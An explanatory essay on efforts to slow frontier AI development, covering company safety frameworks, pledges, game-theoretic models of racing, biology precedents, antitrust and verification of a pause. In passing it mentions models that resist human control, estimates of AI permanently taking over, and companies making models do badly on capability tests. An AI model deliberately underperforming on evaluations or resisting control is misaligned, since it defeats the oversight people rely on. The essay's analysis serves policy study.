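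Such a promise doesn't restrict a company until its models approach the limit, and several companies loosened their promises as that happened. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and said it would announce any such change publicly. It also removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers. Google wrote in its 2025 version that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, though it later extended the rules to new dangers, including models that resist human control. In May 2025, just before releasing its first model under stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude threats from certain employees who already had access to the relevant systems.

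In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic paused alone while competitors continued. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider delaying a model if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and to at least match its competitors' safety efforts.

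By Bicchieri's account, Anthropic acted like a company without a norm to rely on. It had expected others to copy its promise to stop, and it withdrew the promise when they did not do so firmly enough. Yet in November, under this weaker written rule, it acted more cautiously and delayed training its next model.

The frameworks affect what companies do. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had passed one of its thresholds. OpenAI cited the "Critical" level in its own framework when it paused training in August 2026. But each company writes its own thresholds, decides whether a model has passed them, and can change them before making that decision.

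A California law has made part of this mandatory. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines. The law doesn't set the limits in these frameworks, so a company may still weaken its own if it publishes and explains the change. The NIH similarly backed the biologists' rules after 1975, but it also decided how strict they would be.

### How well companies keep their word

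AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including to test models before release, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the files of numbers needed to copy a model). In the most direct check on such promises, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned each one into specific actions that an outsider could look for, then scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

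OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing also scores zero, so these scores don't prove that eleven companies left their models unguarded. Companies also have some reason to keep their defences secret. The study measures how far outsiders can confirm that companies keep their promises, and outsiders can't confirm this for many of the promises.

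In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where safety rules are much older. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored about 50%, so the low scores are partly due to companies not copying one another's better ideas.

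The Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade companies on their safety practices more broadly. In December 2025 the best grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and none of the eight companies got better than a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman AI. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so low grades help its argument, but people who have no such campaign rank the companies similarly. All three assessments predate the embedded evaluators of autumn 2026, who can see much more than a company chooses to publish.

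### Letters, incidents and better models

Even where conduct has changed, letters are only one possible cause. Between 2015 and 2026, models became much more capable, AI agents broke into companies' systems, and governments passed laws. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) traces a sequence from the two letters of 2023 to President Biden's executive order on AI, the British summit that autumn, and an international network of safety institutes that eleven countries and the European Union had agreed on by May 2024. It also warns that greater concern among researchers and the public does not necessarily change policy. As with the other effects that people credit to the pause letter, timing alone is weak evidence of cause. Better evidence would be recorded statements from people about where they got an idea or why they acted on it.

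Such a record exists for the safety frameworks. In 2023 researchers at ARC Evals, as METR was then called, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy and discussed it with companies. When Anthropic published its own that September, it thanked them for their help. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit, and the Seoul promises followed six months later. Several companies then published their first frameworks, citing those promises as the reason. Californian legislators later made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

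Researchers at ARC Evals changed what companies do by drafting a procedure, not by writing an open letter. A company could adopt the procedure without first persuading its rivals, and governments then pressed other companies to copy it. The signatories of the pause letter had also asked for shared safety rules, and the attention they attracted may have made ministers keener to hold a summit, though the evidence for this is the timing.

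The evidence that these initiatives led to the delays of 2026 is much weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed work after their staff signed "Pacing the Frontier". But Altman blamed the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before the letter, and Amodei cited the same incident, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*.

Amodei had also favoured a slower pace before the letter. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that he and Demis Hassabis both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. By September, his sense of urgency and of what rivals might accept had apparently changed more than his opinion. The letter could plausibly have changed his view of what rivals might accept, since OpenAI's chief scientist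 and its chief research officer had both signed it, but neither Altman nor Amodei gave it as a reason for slowing down.

### University researchers

The three tests give different results for universities and companies. University researchers act a little differently than they did a decade ago. Conference rules require them to write about the effects of their work, and more of them study safety. A few, such as Joseph Redmon, have given up a line of research. Hardly any university researchers could train a frontier model, so the fact that they don't isn't evidence of restraint.

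Much less is known about what AI researchers expect of each other. The 2022 survey of language researchers is the only one described here in which participants guessed their colleagues' opinions, and it took place before the letters of 2023. If academics now wrongly believe that most of their colleagues oppose any slowdown, a similar survey could reveal it.

AI researchers strongly disapprove of a narrow range of work. Academics boycotted KAIST over autonomous weapons, and thousands of people protested against a paper on predicting crime from faces. In both cases, the objectors could name exactly what they thought nobody should do. Disapproval of frontier AI work itself seems rarer and more private. One respondent to the AAAI survey complained that "my students graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs", but a professor with this view would presumably still write references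 for those students.

### Company staff

Company staff pass the first test more clearly. Since 2023 it has become normal for the leading companies to test models for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results, which hardly anyone did for GPT-2. Some individuals have also given up jobs. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, said he had left the company and turned down offers from others, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

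Researchers also disapprove of companies that skip safety testing. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on safety tests. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly called xAI's handling of safety completely irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission reckless. They criticised xAI for breaking with industry practice, although no law required such a report. xAI published one the following month, though it may have intended to anyway. Test reports seem to have all three parts of a norm: most companies publish them, people expect the others to, and they criticise those that don't.

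Slowing down is different, because staff do not expect rivals to do it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow the race alone and want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes.

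*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal of May 2026, is aimed at this lack of a shared expectation. Company researchers would pledge to act to slow the development of more capable models, but the pledge would bind them only once it was triggered, so nobody would have to go first. The proposal argues that even an untriggered pledge would mean more than an open letter, because signatories would be declaring themselves ready to make personal sacrifices. It also suggests first surveying researchers about the circumstances in which they would act, which ordinary opinion polls leave out.

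Staff at AI companies also don't generally disapprove of colleagues who continue their work. Evan Hubinger, who had backed Coxon's warning, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He had a respectable reason for staying at Anthropic, since he works on making models safe and thinks the present ones pose little risk. But many of his colleagues work on making models more capable. Coxon and most of his supporters blamed the companies for taking this risk. Alex Turner did publicly criticise Jeff Dean for staying at Google, but over a military contract.

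## Why does restraint hold in some cases and fail in others?

A simple game shows why AI companies may race even if everyone in them would prefer a slower pace.

### A game for two companies

Suppose two AI companies each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to slow down or race. The table shows how good each outcome is for each company, using made-up numbers.

| | B slows | B races |
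|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Axios used the prisoner's dilemma to describe the AI companies' position in the summer of 2026. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow or race. If B slows, A gets a payoff of 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing.

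A promise to slow down changes nothing unless there is a penalty for breaking it. Suppose monitors have a probability p of catching a company that secretly races, which then incurs a penalty F. A company that cheats can expect a payoff of 4 − pF, while one that keeps its word gets 3. Slowing together is therefore stable if pF is at least 1. Monitors have to catch at least half of all cheats if the penalty is 2, but only one in ten if it is 10.

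If F is zero, even perfect monitoring doesn't help. The White House Accord of September 2026 comes close to this. President Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that it sets no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors. F may still be slightly above zero, because being caught breaking the accord would presumably embarrass a company.

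Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a company that rushes ahead is more likely to lose control of what it builds. If B slows, A now does better by slowing too (3 instead of 2). If B races, A still does better by racing (1 instead of 0). Both slowing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and the problem becomes one of trust. With these numbers, A should slow if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Public promises and outside evaluators could be enough to create that confidence, without any penalty.

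Whether AI developers face a dilemma or a problem of trust depends largely on how dangerous they think racing is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which the unsafe choice earns more points in every round. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each. Two who never do can expect 68 if nothing goes wrong, but they run a growing risk of losing everything. Once that risk passes about 13%, they can expect fewer points than the safe players, though the unsafe choice remains tempting in each round.

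*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* applies similar reasoning to two countries that could build superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the countries are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear the technology, both race. If they fear catastrophe more, they may have trouble trusting each other, and if they fear it enough, each pauses regardless of what the other does. In some cases, the leader pauses while the country behind tries to overtake it. Anthony Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, co-wrote the paper, but the paper concedes that the conditions for a stable pause currently look limited.

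Agreements also get harder to keep as more parties join. If each party independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 81% with two parties, 59% with five and 35% with ten.

These models leave out a lot. Real companies choose again every month, so they can answer a rival's cheating by speeding up, and this threat may sustain an agreement without any outside penalty. They can also slow down only a little. Their decisions aren't independent, because one company's breach gives the others a reason to follow. Their employees can leak information or resign. The people who would suffer most from an accident may not work for either company, so their losses don't appear in the table.

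### Virus experiments

In late 2011 an American advisory board reviewed papers from two laboratories that had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it. In January 2012 the main researchers and their colleagues, 39 in all, agreed to stop such work for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) records that they ended the pause a year later. They could not punish a breach, but as in 1974, leading scientists were giving up a narrow class of their own experiments.

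In October 2014, the American government instead paused funding for projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It acted after federal laboratories mistakenly shipped live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. Agency heads could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The health department lifted its pause in December 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing such projects.

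Researchers with federal grants would have found it hard to evade this pause, because applicants had to describe their experiments to the agency that paid for them. But the government could withhold only its own money, and people disagreed about which experiments counted. Under the new procedure, officials reviewed just four proposals in seven years. They approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of this research was escaping review, and finds neither very reassuring.

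The same confusion arose in the Senate in 2021, when Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who ran the agency concerned, argued heatedly over whether the government had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan. Paul, who said it had, meant any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci, who said it had not, meant work that required the special review. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* argues that better safety rules need a more precise definition of the experiments that cause concern.

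In July 2026 the government replaced these rules with a policy that NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy covers any biological agent that could produce certain dangerous results, and institutions that violate it can lose federal funding for up to five years. That is a heavy penalty for a university, but a laboratory that takes no federal money has much less to lose.

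Scientists also find it easier to give up an experiment if they can do something else instead. The 2017 rules allowed a dangerous experiment only if no safer one could answer the same question equally well. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, Evans (2018) objected that this test was too narrow, because research on a different question might serve the same values. For instance, a virologist who wants to prepare for a pandemic might do as much good by working on vaccines as by making a more contagious flu.

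### Edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that future generations inherit the change. Scientists tried to stop it before anyone had used it to produce a child. In March 2015 Edward Lanphier and colleagues called in *Nature* for a voluntary moratorium. A few days later, a group that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, both organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, strongly discouraged its use in patients. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society.

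In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. He had told several American scientists about his plans. Some had objected privately, but none had warned the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, again including Berg, called for a different kind of moratorium, in which governments would promise not to allow any clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Laboratory research could continue as long as nobody started a pregnancy. Governments never agreed on a joint moratorium, although many countries already had laws against the practice. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he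 did not get permission. By the end of 2025, no other scientist was publicly known to have followed He's example.

The restraint failed once and has mostly held since. A single failure isn't surprising in a field where many laboratories have the necessary skills. If 100 laboratories each independently had a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all of them would comply would be only about 37%. He Jiankui's prison sentence also made the penalty much clearer to anyone considering a similar experiment, but it came too late to protect the twins, who will live with whatever changes he made to their DNA.

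### What history can show

Studies of other technologies give conflicting impressions of how common restraint is. Katja Grace argued in a 2022 essay, "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI", that people often leave valuable technologies alone. Her examples included human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American rules held back work on those vaccines for more than 25 years. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, by contrast, start from the fact that arms control is rare. Their explanation, as Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, is that a country has to reveal things that could threaten its security in order to prove that it is complying.

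Both impressions depend on which cases people look at. Finding examples of restraint doesn't show how often attempts at it succeed. Some technologies may look forbidden when they were merely unprofitable or didn't work. Others may have been abandoned so early that historians never heard of them. A ban can also look successful because the cheating is secret, as when the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty against them. And most restraint is temporary, so a historian's verdict may depend on the year, as with the strep A rules, which would have looked permanent in 1990.

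With those cautions, six conditions seem to make restraint easier. The table compares three cases from biology with the proposed slowdown in AI.

| Condition | Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Virus funding pause, 2014–17 | Heritable genome editing | Slower frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | Two types of experiment | Three kinds of virus, but disputed wording | Starting a pregnancy with edited DNA | No agreed measure |
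| Few actors | A small field | Few laboratories | Many capable laboratories | A handful of companies |
| Observable breaches | Colleagues would probably have heard | Applicants had to describe their work | Often only after a birth | Hard to see from outside |
| Control by funders or journals | Funders took control afterwards | Strong over federal grants | Partial, alongside national laws | Weak, since companies pay for the work |
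| Low commercial stakes | Yes | Yes | So far | No |
| Acceptable substitute | Safer experiments | Other research on pandemics | Embryo screening for most couples | Selling existing models, safety research |

Three or four cases are too few to show which conditions matter most, but they suggest that a narrow definition isn't enough, since He Jiankui clearly did what scientists had warned against. Very few companies can train a frontier model, which should make restraint easier in AI. The biggest obstacle is the commercial stakes. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

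### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

The AI companies face a further problem because, unlike the biologists, they compete to sell products. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing a justification, including bare agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might treat an agreed pause this way, since the companies would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

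Good motives might not protect AI companies even if the judges did weigh benefits against harms. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The court rejected the association's argument that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings, calling it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could reply that their product threatens people who never bought it, and Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to that. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and damages of three times the actual loss.

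The legal risk depends on the design:

- A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it has little to fear.
- Companies that each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses, have a more defensible arrangement.
- Companies that formally promise each other to pause run the greatest risk.

Commitments, inspections and penalties would help an agreement work by raising p and F in the game above, but they would also make it easier to challenge in court, because they help prove that competitors made a deal.

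In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

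The case for an antitrust exemption is that cautious companies may give up joint safety work merely because regulators might object, as an article in Lawfare argues. Companies currently have little official guidance. The competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration in 2024 and only began asking for views on new ones in February 2026, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). A company can ask the agencies for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security notes that this often takes months.

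Opponents of an antitrust exemption for AI companies suspect that the companies want protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the companies didn't need an exemption to talk about safety. Most of the competition experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help.

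The two sides disagree partly because they treat safety talks and a slowdown as the same thing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. That is a good precedent for telling a rival about a dangerous flaw in a model, but it doesn't cover an agreement on how fast to develop the next model. Opponents of an antitrust exemption are probably right that companies can discuss safety without one, but their case is weaker if they mean that companies can already agree to slow down.

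Congress could avoid the problem by ordering companies to stop when a model passes a certain level of capability. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Such a law would also penalize cheating, and elected politicians rather than companies would set the terms. The laws that Amodei and Sam Altman proposed in November 2026 would work roughly this way, but Congress has not passed either.

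### But what about China?

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. The most common argument against slowing down is that China would catch up and then lead in a technology with great military and economic value. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and cited a plan by the Chinese company Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence.

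One reply is that the United States could slow down for a while and still stay ahead. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American methods and training on the output of American models. If China got too close, American companies could speed up again. Gan's model takes its one-year figure from the AI Futures Project, so it doesn't independently support the estimate.

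Racing might not preserve the American lead. The AI Futures Project believes American companies are far from able to keep out foreign spies, so China might obtain a powerful new model soon after an American company finishes it. Slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the lead.

Others dispute that racing serves a country's interests at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, then argues that they overestimate the value of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The argument is persuasive if governments take the danger seriously, but a government that doesn't will still see a dilemma.

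These replies support a slowdown of months, not a long pause by one country alone. Gan also finds that some national rules could make the world less safe while the other country races. In one version of Gan's model, limiting monthly risk or making companies use older AI models for their research lowers the leading country's risk of causing a catastrophe but raises the global risk. Such rules slow the leader most when AI is already very capable, so the rival catches up at the most dangerous stage. The waiting period that Amodei wants to make compulsory is a milder rule of this kind. The result depends on assumed numbers, but it is a good reason to test how a proposed rule would work if a rival didn't follow it.

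### What inspectors would measure

An inspector can't directly measure "the pace of AI". The AI Futures Project suggests four things that inspectors could check instead.

| Measure | Example of a limit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use of computing power | At least 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research | Companies may disguise work on capabilities |
| Capability | Tighter limits if models improve too fast | A company could make its models do badly on tests |
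| Age of models used in AI research | At least nine months since training | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk | At most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Assessors must estimate something nobody has observed |

Safety research would be especially hard to distinguish from other research, since much research counts as both. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes requiring companies to publish nearly all the results and code they produce with the computing power they set aside for safety. A company could still use that computing power to improve its models, but its competitors would get the discoveries for free.

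The limit on risk is the most direct measure and the easiest to dispute. Even a 1% risk each month is very high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. The AI Futures Project proposes such a high limit because it thinks the alternative could be far worse. In its worked example, the chance that AI permanently takes over is 75% if countries race, and careful regulation by one country reduces it only to about 40%.

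Within one country, auditors with the same access as employees could check most of these limits, much as METR's staff now check safety practices at Anthropic. Two rival countries would need more extensive checks. Under "Plan A", the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between the United States and China, each side would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and visit data centres, and companies could train models only on computers the inspectors had audited. The hardest part would be finding undeclared chips.

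A pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's model, if the country behind cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that kept to the pause, but two years later it would need less than six. The other side would have less time to respond, so it would have to spend more on monitoring, until monitoring cost more than the agreement was worth.

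In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts about 19 months. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends it to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never becomes worthwhile. The pause in Plan A is meant to last five years. Under the model, the two countries would be more likely to keep it if they also agreed to build fewer chips.
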